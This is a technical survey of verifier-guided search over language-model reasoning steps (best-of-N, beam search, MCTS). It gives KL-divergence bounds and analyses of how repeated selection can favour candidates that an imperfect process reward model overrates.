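# Stepwise search over reasoning and agent actions: how repeated selection exploits verifier errors

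## How search over reasoning steps works

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples one, so it can answer the same question differently on each run. Developers use this variation by sampling several answers, scoring them with a second model and keeping the one with the highest score. Search over reasoning steps applies this kind of selection before the answer is complete. The language model generates several versions of the next step, the second model scores the partial solutions, and the search continues only from those with the highest scores.

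A generator model proposes text, and a learned verifier model scores it. Both usually stay fixed during the search, which uses more computation on a single question as it runs. Because the verifier is an approximation, it scores some candidates higher than they deserve, and a search for high scores will select those candidates along with the good ones. Verifier exploitation occurs when a candidate wins because the verifier overrates it. How vulnerable a search is to exploitation depends on how often it selects, which scores it uses, and whether it can reverse a selection.

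Most experiments on the subject use math problems, because a program can check the final answer against an answer key. They often use GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder problems at the level of high-school competitions.

### Steps and prefixes

Search over reasoning steps requires points at which to stop and compare candidates. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a generator built on GPT-4 to put each step on a new line. Similar formats are now standard. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) treat a step as a coherent stretch of reasoning that ends at a blank line.

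In one problem that Lightman and colleagues showed to their labellers, the task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. In the solution, x is the numerator and 3x − 7 is the denominator, so x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. This becomes 5x = 6x − 14, which gives x = 14. The question and the steps written so far are together called a prefix. When a language model works as an agent, for example by operating a web browser, each step is one action.

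Joo and Klabjan define a prefix as viable if at least one complete solution that begins with it ends in the right answer. Taken literally, this condition is easy to meet, because a later step can always retract an earlier mistake. Experimenters therefore test viability by sampling. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) had a generator complete each prefix 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted the prefix as valid if any attempt reached the right answer. A prefix that fails such a test might still lead to the right answer with more attempts or a stronger generator.

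### What a score can mean

A verifier typically returns a number between 0 and 1 for each prefix. This number may be the probability that the latest step is correct, or it may be a value estimate, which is the probability that the prefix will end in a right answer. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) describes the difference as one of direction, because correctness concerns the steps already written while value concerns the answer they will lead to.

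The fraction problem shows how a step's correctness can differ from its value. Suppose the generator squares both sides of x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. The new equation follows validly, so a verifier of correctness should give the step a high score. But squaring introduces a second solution, x = 14/11, which does not satisfy the original equation, and a generator that fails to discard it may answer wrongly. A good value estimate would therefore drop somewhat at this step. In other cases, a step contains a mistake that a later step repairs or cancels, so its correctness is zero but its value is well above zero.

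A verifier trained to score each step is usually called a process reward model (PRM), whether it judges the step's correctness or estimates something closer to a value function. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reserves the name for the first kind and notes that other work uses it for the second. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) insist on the same distinction in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* and argue that common training methods blur it. Human labels can also mix the two meanings. The annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) looked for the first "significant error", which could be either a step that was wrong or one that made the correct solution unreachable unless it was revised.

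A search has to choose which prefix to extend, so it needs an estimate of each prefix's chance of success. Yu, Gao and Wang prefer value estimates for this reason. Locating the mistake in a finished solution requires a verifier of correctness, and Zhang and colleagues found that value-like labels worked badly for that purpose.

### How researchers train verifiers

Lightman and colleagues paid people to read solutions to MATH problems and label each step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were subtly misleading, or valid but poor suggestions. The training labels stop at the first incorrect step. This simplifies the comparison with verifiers trained only on whether a whole solution is right, and it keeps the labelling work similar, since a person who judges a whole solution also has to look for its first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.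 The verifier learns to predict the label after the last token of each step. The team chose to label wrong solutions that its current verifier rated highly, since the verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each.

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with sampling. From each step of a solution, a language model called the completer writes several continuations through to a final answer, and a program checks those answers. A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and a hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. If 3 of 8 continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. In the terms used above, the soft label is a value estimate and the hard label is a sampled test of viability.

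Either label depends on the completer. Zhang and colleagues point out that a completer can reach the right answer from a wrong step and fail from a correct one. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) still uses the method for software tests. It scores a step by comparing its sampled continuations with those from the prefix before it. For a first step, or a step after a prefix with no successful continuation, it instead requires at least half of the continuations to succeed.

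Yu, Gao and Wang train a verifier without the extra computation of sampling continuations. They mark each complete solution 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, then copy that mark onto every step. Training minimises the squared difference between the verifier's score and the mark. Suppose a prefix occurs in m training solutions with marks y₁ to yₘ. The score v that minimises the sum of (v − yᵢ)² is the average of the marks, which is the share of solutions through that prefix that ended correctly. Training on final-answer marks therefore produces a value estimate for partial solutions. However, a long prefix rarely occurs twice in the training data, so the estimate depends on how well the network generalises from similar prefixes.

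### The search procedures

Best-of-N is the simplest procedure. The generator writes N complete outputs independently, the verifier scores each one, and the procedure returns the one with the highest score. Selection happens only once, after all N outputs are complete, so the verifier doesn't need to score partial outputs.

With a PRM, the designer still has to combine the step scores into one score for the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the verifier's probability that every step is correct. Wang, Li and colleagues take the lowest. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses the score of the last step. These rules can give very different results. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 receives 0.36 by multiplication, 0.5 by the minimum and 0.9 by the last step. Snell and colleagues also add up the scores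 of all outputs that share a final answer, and choose the answer with the largest total.

Step-level best-of-n selects among n candidates at each step of a solution. The generator writes n candidates for the first step, the verifier scores the n resulting prefixes, and the search keeps the best and permanently discards the other n − 1. It then samples n candidates for the second step from the remaining prefix, and repeats until the solution ends. The number of candidates at each selection is the width of the search, and the number of successive selections is its depth. Selection depends entirely on prefix scores, because the search produces only one finished output and has no others to compare it with.

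Beam search keeps several prefixes at each step. The version that Yu, Li and Wang use compares K candidates, keeps the best b, and samples K/b continuations from each, which brings the total back to K. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the search keeps 4 prefixes and samples 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each, so the verifier ranks 16, 32 or 48 candidates at a time. "Beam width" usually means the number of prefixes kept, but Snell and colleagues use it for the number of continuations per prefix.

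Once the surviving solutions are complete, the search selects one of them. Beam search therefore relies on prefix scores at every step and on a score for complete outputs at the end. Joo and Klabjan note that it becomes best-of-N if each prefix gets a single continuation, because nothing is pruned, and step-level best-of-n if the search keeps only one prefix.

When beam search drops a prefix that falls outside the best b, it permanently loses every solution that would have continued from that prefix. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) stresses that accurate scores at later steps cannot recover those solutions. The paper analyzes a variant that ranks prefixes by the generator's own probabilities and uses a reward model only for complete outputs, but the loss would be permanent with any score because pruning causes it. Keeping more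 prefixes gives some protection, because the search is certain to fail only once non-viable prefixes fill all b places.

In lookahead search, the generator continues each candidate for up to k further steps, and the verifier's score at the end of that continuation is used to rank the candidate. Snell and colleagues run the continuation at temperature zero, which removes the randomness from sampling. Beam search is the case k = 0. Increasing k does not make the search deeper, because it adds no selections. If k is large enough to reach the end of the solution, the search uses scores for finished outputs even when choosing the first step. Otherwise, it uses scores for longer prefixes than beam search does. As in beam search, discarded candidates are never revisited. Snell and colleagues calculate that lookahead search requires k + 1 times as much sampling as beam search with the same number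 of candidates.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) stores the branches it has opened and can go back to them. Researchers developed it in 2006 for programs that play the board game Go. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, divide each iteration into four phases, which carry over to language models as follows:

1. Selection. Starting from the question, the search moves down the stored tree, choosing one branch at each level, until it reaches a prefix with no stored continuations.
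2. Expansion. The generator samples one or more next steps, and the search adds them to the tree.
3. Simulation, also called a rollout. The generator writes on from a new prefix to a complete output, which then receives a score.
4. Backpropagation. The search adds this score to the running average of every prefix on the path back to the question, and adds one to its count of visits.

The usual rule for the selection phase, UCT, picks the step a that maximises

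Q(s, a) + C √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) ),

where s is the current prefix, Q(s, a) is the average score of outputs that passed through a, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, a) is the number of those visits that chose a. The second term is a bonus for branches that the search has rarely tried. The constant C sets its size, and √2 is a common first choice for scores between 0 and 1.

A simulation in Go ends in an actual win or loss, but search with language models seldom has such a reliable outcome to use. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025), a PRM scores the complete solution, so Q is an average of learned scores, including their errors. Other versions score intermediate prefixes too. Designs also differ in backpropagation. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes systems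 that pass up the highest score below a prefix instead of the average. Using the maximum carries a single overrated output's score all the way to the top of the tree, while averaging dilutes that score but also dilutes the score of one good solution among many bad ones.

MCTS visits a low-scoring branch less often instead of deleting it, and the branch's exploration bonus grows while the search visits others. The search rejects a branch for good only when the computing budget runs out and it must pick one. In classic MCTS, it picks the branch with the best average result. Any step that the generator never sampled during expansion is also missing from the tree, however good it might have been.

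Greedy best-first search, which Cinquin and colleagues also describe, relies more heavily on prefix scores. It always extends the highest-scoring unexpanded prefix anywhere in the tree, so it returns to an old branch only when the verifier scores a prefix there highest.

### An example of pruning

In this invented example, four prefixes compete and only the third, C, is viable. The last column shows the scores they would receive if the generator continued each one once to a complete solution and C's continuation reached the right answer.

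| Prefix | Viable | Score now | Beam of two | Score when complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0.81 | kept | 0.35 |
| B | no | 0.78 | kept | 0.52 |
| C | yes | 0.74 | discarded | 0.88 |
| D | no | 0.40 | discarded | 0.20 |

C scores 0.04 too low to stay in the beam, so the search continues only from A and B. Neither is viable, which means no continuation of either can end in the right answer. Sampling more candidates or using a perfect verifier at every later step would not help. Best-of-4 would have completed all four candidates before scoring them, and with the figures in the table it would have picked C.

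The outcome is less certain than the table suggests. "Viable" means only that a right answer is possible, and best-of-4 gives C a single continuation, which could go wrong. A beam of three would have kept C and could have sampled several continuations of it, which is the advantage of searching by steps. But those continuations would have to outrank the descendants of A and B at every later selection.

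MCTS would not abandon prefix C as quickly. Suppose the four scores in the third column are the average results after one visit to each prefix, the averages don't change, and the formula's constant C is √2. The fifth visit goes to A, which shrinks A's bonus, so the sixth goes to B. The seventh goes to prefix C, the viable one.

The case is invented but realistic. Yu, Li and Wang examined searches with Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B that used a verifier trained on final answers to select 8 of 64 candidates. Depending on the model and the problems, 77% to 89% of the failed searches had valid prefixes available at some step but kept none of them.

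### Coverage and the accuracy of the chosen answer

Suppose the completed version of A scores 0.90 instead of 0.35. Best-of-4 then returns A's wrong answer, even though C's right answer is among the four. This problem counts toward coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled output is correct. It doesn't count toward accuracy, which here means the share for which the chosen output is correct, the measure that matters to a user. Accuracy therefore can't exceed coverage for any rule that picks one output from the same set.

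If each independent output is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of N outputs is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For any p above zero, this approaches 1 as N grows. With p = 0.01, it is 63% for 100 samples and nearly 100% for 1,000. The chance that the verifier chooses a correct output need not approach 1, because each additional sample can also be a wrong output that the verifier overrates.

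In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) compared coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sampled solution, with the accuracy of the chosen answer. They sampled up to 10,000 solutions per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the largest accuracy gain from majority voting or a reward model was from 40.50% to 41.41%. There is also a gap with only 8 solutions per problem. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Cinquin and colleagues report an average coverage of 79.8% over 23 sets of problems and a best-of-8 accuracy of 72.7%.

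An exact checker, such as the one for the proof language Lean, is a program that decides mechanically whether an output meets a formal specification. With such a checker, coverage and accuracy are equal, because the system can return any sampled proof that passes. On ordinary mathematics problems, coverage also slightly overstates performance, since it usually counts a correct final answer even when the reasoning behind it is wrong.

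In a stepwise search, pruning can remove every route to the right answer, which lowers the coverage of the surviving outputs. The final selection can then pick a wrong answer from those outputs. Yu, Li and Wang compare the coverage of beam search with that of an equal number of independent samples, so errors in the final selection cannot affect their figures. Snell and colleagues and Cinquin and colleagues report the accuracy of the answer the search returns, so a bad result in their figures may come from pruning, the final selection or both.

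## Mathematical analysis: how selection adds up over steps

The selection pressure of a search is how far it moves the outputs away from what the generator would produce on its own. Let p(y) be the probability that the generator writes output y when sampled once, and let q(y) be the probability that the whole search returns y. The density ratio q(y)/p(y) is the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of y. If the generator writes a certain solution once in 1,000 attempts and the search returns it once in 20 runs, the ratio is 50.

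Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence combines these ratios into one number. It is the average logarithm of the ratio over the outputs that the procedure returns:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) ).

KL is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. A KL of zero means selection has not changed the distribution of outputs. A KL of 3 nats means selection has made a typical returned output about 20 (e³) times as likely as before.

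### One selection

Best-of-n can return an output y only if at least one of its n samples is y. Each sample is y with probability p(y), so the chance that at least one is y is at most n × p(y). Best-of-n therefore can't make any output more than n times as likely as it is in a single sample, however the verifier scores it.

The KL divergence has a tighter bound, log n − (n − 1)/n. Researchers had long treated this formula as the exact value, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound.

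The formula follows from an idealised case in which no two outputs share a score. Each output has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the generator's outputs that score lower. A single sample's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n samples ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of its rank at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Since the density for a single sample is 1 everywhere, n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the density ratio at rank u. The KL is the average of this ratio's logarithm, log n + (n − 1) log u, over best-of-n samples. The average of log u over these samples is −1/n, so the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n.

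For n = 4 this gives 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats, and for n = 1,000 it gives 5.9. At large n, each doubling of the number of samples adds only about 0.7 nats, so raising this value by selecting once quickly requires many more samples.

### Many selections

Step-level best-of-n repeats this selection at every step. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version called blockwise best-of-K, in which each step is a fixed-length block of tokens.

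Suppose an output y consists of T steps, s₁ to s_T. Its probability under the generator is the probability of s₁, times the probability of s₂ given s₁, and so on. Its probability under the search is a product of the same form, so the density ratio of the whole output is the product of the ratios of its steps. Each step's ratio is at most n, so the product is at most n^T.

Logarithms turn the product into a sum. The KL for the whole output is therefore the expected sum of the KLs of the steps, an identity that *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states for single tokens and *Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves. Each selection contributes at most log n − (n − 1)/n, so T selections contribute at most

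T × ( log n − (n − 1)/n ).

Beirami and colleagues prove this bound for blockwise selection. Outputs differ in length, so the bound uses the average number of blocks in the outputs the search returns. It holds for any method of scoring prefixes.

A search with 4 candidates per step and 10 steps has a KL of at most 10 × 0.64 = 6.4 nats. Best-of-N would need about 1,600 complete outputs to reach the same figure with a single selection. The stepwise search generates only 40 steps, as much text as 4 complete outputs, while best-of-4 over complete outputs has a KL of at most 0.64 nats. The density ratio for the stepwise search can reach 4¹⁰, or about a million.

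| Width n | Depth T | KL at most (nats) | N for the same KL in best-of-N | Density ratio at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.64 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.2 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 10 | 6.4 | 1,600 | 1 million |
| 4 | 20 | 12.7 | 900,000 | 1 trillion |
| 2 | 10 | 1.9 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 10 | 18.4 | 250 million | 1 trillion |

The amount of generated text grows in proportion to the number of candidates per step, so 16 candidates require four times as much text as 4. But a designer can add steps without generating more text by dividing the same solution into shorter pieces. Using 20 short steps instead of 10 long ones doubles the upper bound on the KL divergence.

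Stepwise search reaches much further into the generator's rare outputs than best-of-1,600 does, although the two have equal KL. Best-of-1,600 can make an output at most 1,600 times as likely. In the idealised case without ties, about 37% of the outputs from the 10-step search exceed that ratio. An output reaches the full factor of a million only if every step ranks at the very top of what the generator could have written there.

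Beam search multiplies the density ratio more slowly. If each step has K candidates and b survivors, each survivor gets K/b continuations. The generator writes a particular first step K × p(s₁) times on average, and each later step multiplies the expected number of copies by at most K/b times that step's probability. Over T steps, the density ratio is therefore at most K × (K/b)^(T−1). With 16 candidates, 4 survivors and 10 steps, the limit is about 4 million, compared with about a trillion for a search that generates the same amount of text but keeps a single prefix. If b equals K, the search becomes best-of-K and the limit falls to K.

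Mudgal and colleagues tested how far repeated selection among a few candidates can replace a single selection among many. In one experiment, they selected for longer replies from PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, because a program can measure length without error. Selecting among 6 candidates for each block produced nearly the same length and KL as best-of-50. The formulas give 0.96 nats per block for 6 candidates and 2.93 nats for best-of-50, so this match corresponds to about three blocks per reply.

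The trade-off was less favourable when the goal was helpful and harmless replies, judged by a larger model, PaLM 2-L. Blockwise selection did substantially better than the unaided generator, but it did not match best-of-K at the same KL, and shorter blocks generally did worse than longer ones. One likely reason is that the prefix scorers were less accurate. On held-out pairs of replies, the two prefix scorers agreed with human preferences about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model for complete replies. The KL figures for both kinds of selection were also upper bounds, not measurements. Short blocks are more likely to repeat among the candidates, so their true KL may lie further below the bound, which would make them look worse than they are.

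### How the same multiplication saves computation

The growth of the density ratio is an advantage when the scores are right. In a ten-step problem with two equally likely options at each step and only one correct sequence, the generator finds that sequence once in 1,024 attempts on average. A step-level search with 4 candidates and a perfect verifier goes wrong at a step only if all 4 candidates are wrong, which happens 1 time in 16. It gets through all ten steps with probability (15/16)¹⁰, or 52%. Best-of-4 over complete outputs generates the same amount of text but succeeds 0.4% of the time. Best-of-1,600 succeeds 79% of the time but generates 400 times as much text.

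In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) analyze this advantage in general. They ask how much work it takes to sample from a target distribution, such as the generator's outputs restricted to the correct ones. Their measure is the coverage coefficient, a density ratio that is different from coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample. The sequence-level coefficient is the largest ratio of the target's probability for a complete output to the generator's. The action-level coefficient is the largest such ratio for a single step, given the steps before it.

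In the ten-step problem, the target puts all its probability on one sequence. The generator chooses the correct option half the time at each step, so the action-level coefficient is 2 and the sequence-level coefficient is 2^10, or 1,024. For outputs of H steps, the sequence-level coefficient can be 2^H or more even when the action-level coefficient is at most 2.

These coefficients determine how many draws rejection sampling needs. Rejection sampling draws candidates from the generator and randomly accepts or rejects them so that the accepted ones follow the target distribution. With complete outputs, the number of draws grows in proportion to the sequence-level coefficient. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* uses the same largest ratio to bound the error of approximate rejection sampling. With single steps, the number of draws is roughly H times the action-level coefficient. For the ten-step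 problem, sampling complete outputs takes about 1,024 outputs, or 10,240 steps, while sampling one step at a time takes about 20 steps.

Sampling from the target step by step requires the exact value of each prefix, which is its true chance of success if the generator continues alone. The target's probability for a next step is proportional to the generator's probability for that step multiplied by the value of the resulting prefix. A sampler that follows this rule at every step reproduces the target exactly.

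Without scores for prefixes, every method needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, on some problems, any method that can score only complete outputs needs a number of evaluations proportional to the sequence-level coefficient. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) constructs a task on binary strings of length D for which every algorithm without a prefix verifier needs at least 2^(D−1) queries to the generator on average. For strings of length 20, that is more than 500,000 queries.

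The guarantee covers sampling in proportion to the values, not always keeping the highest. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which beam search fails even though every value is exact. In a version with 20 binary choices, an output that starts with 1 always earns a reward of 1/512. An output that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten choices are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The generator meets that condition with probability 1/1,024, so a prefix that starts with 0 has a value of 1/1,024, half that of one that starts with 1. Unless beam search keeps more than 512 prefixes, it discards every one that starts with 0 and ends with a reward of 1/512. Sampling in proportion to the values starts with 0 a third of the time and earns at least 1/3 on average. Beam search fails because each value is the average reward when the generator finishes unaided, even though the search could steer the later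 choices.

Computing exact values is also typically intractable, as Rohatgi and colleagues note, so a practical search has to use learned estimates. Small errors in those estimates can compound over many steps.

### What the bounds leave open

The figure of 6.4 nats for 4 candidates and 10 steps is an upper bound, and a real search usually stays below it. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that for best-of-n to reach its bound exactly, every output must have its own score and the scores must vary continuously. Text can only approximate these conditions, because a generator has a finite number of possible outputs and sometimes writes the same one twice.

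Duplicates matter more when the next step is more predictable. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the true KL falls short of the formula by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With 4 candidates and δ = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.024 nats. But if a generator has only two equally likely outputs, the true KL can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples it draws, while the formula grows without limit. Beirami and colleagues found a similar gap with Google's Gemma 2 9B on prompts with predictable replies, such as a question about the capital of France. The formula was well above their estimates of the true KL even at around 20 samples.

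Mathematical solutions contain many predictable steps, such as multiplications, and selection at those steps adds little to the KL. In the invented ten-step problem, where every step has only two options and all prefixes tie once the search goes wrong, the KL is about 3.5 nats instead of 6.4.

Randomness in the scores also reduces the distance. The search can reach the bound only if each score depends solely on the candidate and its prefix. If the search scores a step by sampling one continuation from it, the step may be selected because its continuation was lucky. Selection then favours particular steps less strongly than the formula assumes. If the scores are purely random, the search still discards three of every four candidates, but the KL is zero.

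Moving far from the generator is not necessarily harmful. If the generator solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts, a procedure that always returned a correct answer would have to move far from it. Beirami and colleagues calculate the distance for a procedure that resamples until an output passes a threshold. If outputs pass with probability w, the KL is log(1/w), which is 6.9 nats for w = 1/1,024. This exceeds the ceiling for the 10-step search, and all of it is useful. In the same problem, a verifier that preferred the wrong option would move the first step by 0.46 nats, exactly as far as a perfect verifier would, but in the wrong direction. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* stresses that the effectiveness of best-of-N depends critically on the quality of the scoring model.

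KL limits how much selection can raise the scores. Mroueh proves that if the scores of the generator's outputs have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, selection can raise the average score by at most σ√(2 × KL). The limit is 1.1 standard deviations for one selection (0.64 nats) and 3.6 for ten (6.4 nats), about three times as large. The bound is the same whether the rise comes from better outputs or from outputs that the verifier overrates.

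## Mathematical analysis: when verifier errors make selection harmful

Stronger selection raises accuracy if most of the candidates with the very highest scores are good, and lowers it if the verifier overrates most of them. Researchers have derived both outcomes mathematically, and their conclusions differ mainly because they assume different kinds of verifier error.

### The best of many wrong candidates

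Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, analyze a single selection in beam search. In their model, one of n candidates is correct and the rest are wrong. The correct candidate's true quality is higher than the others' by Δ. Each candidate's score is its true quality plus a random error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

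The verifier overrates any given wrong candidate as often as it underrates it. But the highest-scoring wrong candidate probably has a large positive error, which tends to grow with the number of wrong candidates. On average, its score exceeds its true quality by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)). The correct candidate's score has no such upward bias, because there is only one correct candidate.

The bonus equals the quality gap Δ when the number of candidates is

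n̂ = 1 + exp( Δ² / 2σ² ).

n̂ is about 2.6 candidates if Δ = σ, 16 if Δ = 2.33σ and 91 if Δ = 3σ. Because n̂ grows exponentially with the square of Δ/σ, halving the errors at Δ = 2.33σ raises it from 16 to about 52,000. Dalal and colleagues call n̂ the maximum useful pool and expect search to degrade performance beyond it. In their experiments, wider beams lowered accuracy when the scoring was poor.

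However, selection still beats a random pick at n̂, where the highest-scoring wrong candidate and the correct one have about the same average score and the choice between them is roughly even. With Δ = 2.33σ and 16 candidates, the correct one gets the highest score 70% of the time, while a random pick is right 6% of the time. With 100 candidates, the figures are 44% and 1%. The 70% is more than half because the square-root formula overstates the bonus in small pools. It gives 2.33σ for 15 wrong candidates, while a more exact formula in the same paper gives 1.77σ.

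The chance of choosing correctly falls as the pool grows, from 95% with 2 candidates to 88% with 4 and 70% with 16, because the model includes only one correct candidate and every added one is wrong. That could happen if only one next step is right and the search discards duplicates. But if the candidates are independent samples from a generator, the expected share of correct ones is the same in a pool of 100 as in a pool of 4. Dalal and colleagues describe their assumption as the hardest case for beam search. They add that their bound is also pessimistic because a beam of k prefixes loses the correct one only if at least k wrong ones outscore it.

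### From one selection to a whole solution

Joo and Klabjan allow any number of viable prefixes and add a bounded bias to each score along with the normal error. They then derive a lower bound on the probability that step-level best-of-n picks a non-viable prefix even though viable ones are available.

Their proof places a cutoff at a distance λ above the highest score that any viable prefix would get without random error. The search is certain to fail if every viable prefix scores below the cutoff and at least one non-viable prefix scores above it. With v viable and m non-viable prefixes, the probability of failure is therefore at least

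Φ(λ/σ)^v × [ 1 − Φ( (Γ + λ)/σ )^m ].

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and Γ is the largest lead that any viable prefix has over any non-viable one before random error is added. The bound holds for every λ, so it is most informative at the λ that makes the expression largest.

Suppose Γ is 2σ. With one viable prefix and three non-viable ones, the search fails at least 6.5% of the time. If the viable prefix leads each of the others by exactly 2σ, it fails 18% of the time. With one viable prefix and 15 non-viable ones, the lower bound rises to 20%. But if the pool grows to 16 in the original proportions, with 4 viable and 12 non-viable prefixes, the lower bound falls to 1.8%, because the additional viable prefixes can also score high by luck and the search needs to keep only one of them. As in the analysis by Dalal and colleagues, a larger pool is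 more dangerous only if the share of good candidates shrinks.

A second theorem also covers the case where the generator proposes no viable step. If each sampled step is viable with probability p, all n candidates are non-viable with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.3, this is 24% with 4 candidates and 0.3% with 16. Sampling more candidates therefore makes it more likely that at least one is viable, but it also adds non-viable candidates that might be selected because of a large verifier error. Joo and Klabjan conclude that the net effect depends on which of these two effects grows faster.

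The search makes such a choice at every step and cannot undo it, so the probabilities of keeping a viable prefix multiply across steps. If the search loses its last viable prefix with probability 3% at each step, it is still viable after 20 steps with probability 0.97²⁰, or 54%. Long solutions are therefore risky because they involve many selections, even if errors are no larger at later steps. Joo and Klabjan assume that errors never grow from one step to the next, since the verifier can judge more easily when the answer is near.

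Errors also compound over steps for a generator without a verifier, so the multiplication alone doesn't show that selection is harmful. If the generator takes a viable step 90% of the time, it is still on a viable path after 20 steps only 12% of the time. A search with a 3% chance of failure per step does much better. It would be a bad choice only if another use of the same computation, such as best-of-N, did better still.

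Beam search that keeps w prefixes loses every viable one only if at least w non-viable prefixes outscore all the viable ones at the same step. Suppose there are 15 non-viable prefixes, and each independently has a 5% chance of scoring high enough to do so. The chance that at least one does is 54%, but the chance that at least four do is only 0.5%. A wider beam gives much less protection if the errors are correlated. When the verifier overrates a prefix because of a persuasive mistake, it may overrate several of its continuations for the same reason, and these can fill the beam together. Joo and Klabjan say that their independent-error model is not meant to represent this case, which they analyze separately.

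### Which errors make a wider pool harmful

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) considers independent candidates when the share of correct ones stays fixed. It proves that as the number of candidates grows, the accuracy of choosing the top-scoring one approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the very highest scores. We therefore can't tell from the verifier's average quality over all candidates whether a wider search will help.

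The following example applies the rule to one selection. The generator is correct 30% of the time. In the first three rows, correct candidates are better by Δ = σ, and the rows differ only in the error distribution. In the last row, the verifier ranks candidates perfectly except for 1% of all candidates, which are wrong but outscore all the others.

| Verifier errors | 1 candidate | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | Limit |
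|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, equally large for all | 30% | 41% | 52% | 70% | 82% | 100% |
| Normal, twice as large for wrong candidates | 30% | 37% | 37% | 22% | 6% | 0% |
| Heavy-tailed (Cauchy, scale σ) | 30% | 36% | 41% | 38% | 32% | 30% |
| Rare, but always the top score | 30% | 50% | 73% | 85% | 53% | 0% |

The first row uses the same errors as Dalal and colleagues and the same ratio of Δ to σ for which their formula gives a useful pool of 2.6 candidates, yet accuracy keeps rising as candidates are added. With two candidates, both are correct 9% of the time and exactly one is correct 42% of the time. When exactly one is correct, it gets the higher score with probability 76%, so the chance of selecting a correct candidate is 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.76, or 41%. With more candidates the winning score is higher, and a higher score is stronger evidence that a candidate is correct. Among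 candidates that score 3σ above the average for wrong candidates, 84% are correct.

Under these conditions, choosing the top-scoring candidate always beats choosing at random. Accuracy can decline only if the share of correct candidates shrinks as the pool grows or the verifier makes a different kind of error.

In the second row, the errors are still normal and average zero, but they vary more for wrong candidates than for correct ones. Wrong candidates therefore produce most of the extreme scores. At 3σ above their average, only 26% of candidates are correct, and at 5σ fewer than 1% are. Such a verifier helps with small pools but is worse than no verifier for large ones. A verifier trained mainly on good solutions could show this pattern if it judged unfamiliar mistakes erratically.

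#### Heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how heavy-tailed errors affect selection. It treats the score as the sum of true quality and error, keeps only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold, and calculates their average true quality as the threshold rises. Using a very high threshold is similar to choosing the highest-scoring output from a very large pool.

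A very high score can come from a very good output or from a very large error. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, almost all extreme scores come from errors, so they carry no information about quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that average quality then returns to what it would be without selection. The third row of the table shows this pattern, with accuracy rising to 41% and then falling back towards 30%. Independent heavy-tailed errors waste the computation spent on selection, but they don't push average quality below its level without selection.

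Their opposite result is that selection can raise quality without limit if quality has no upper limit and the tail of the errors falls off faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does. Errors with exponential tails lie between the two cases. In the example, double-exponential (Laplace) errors of scale σ would let accuracy rise to at most 54%, because the evidence in favour of a correct candidate stops growing at high scores.

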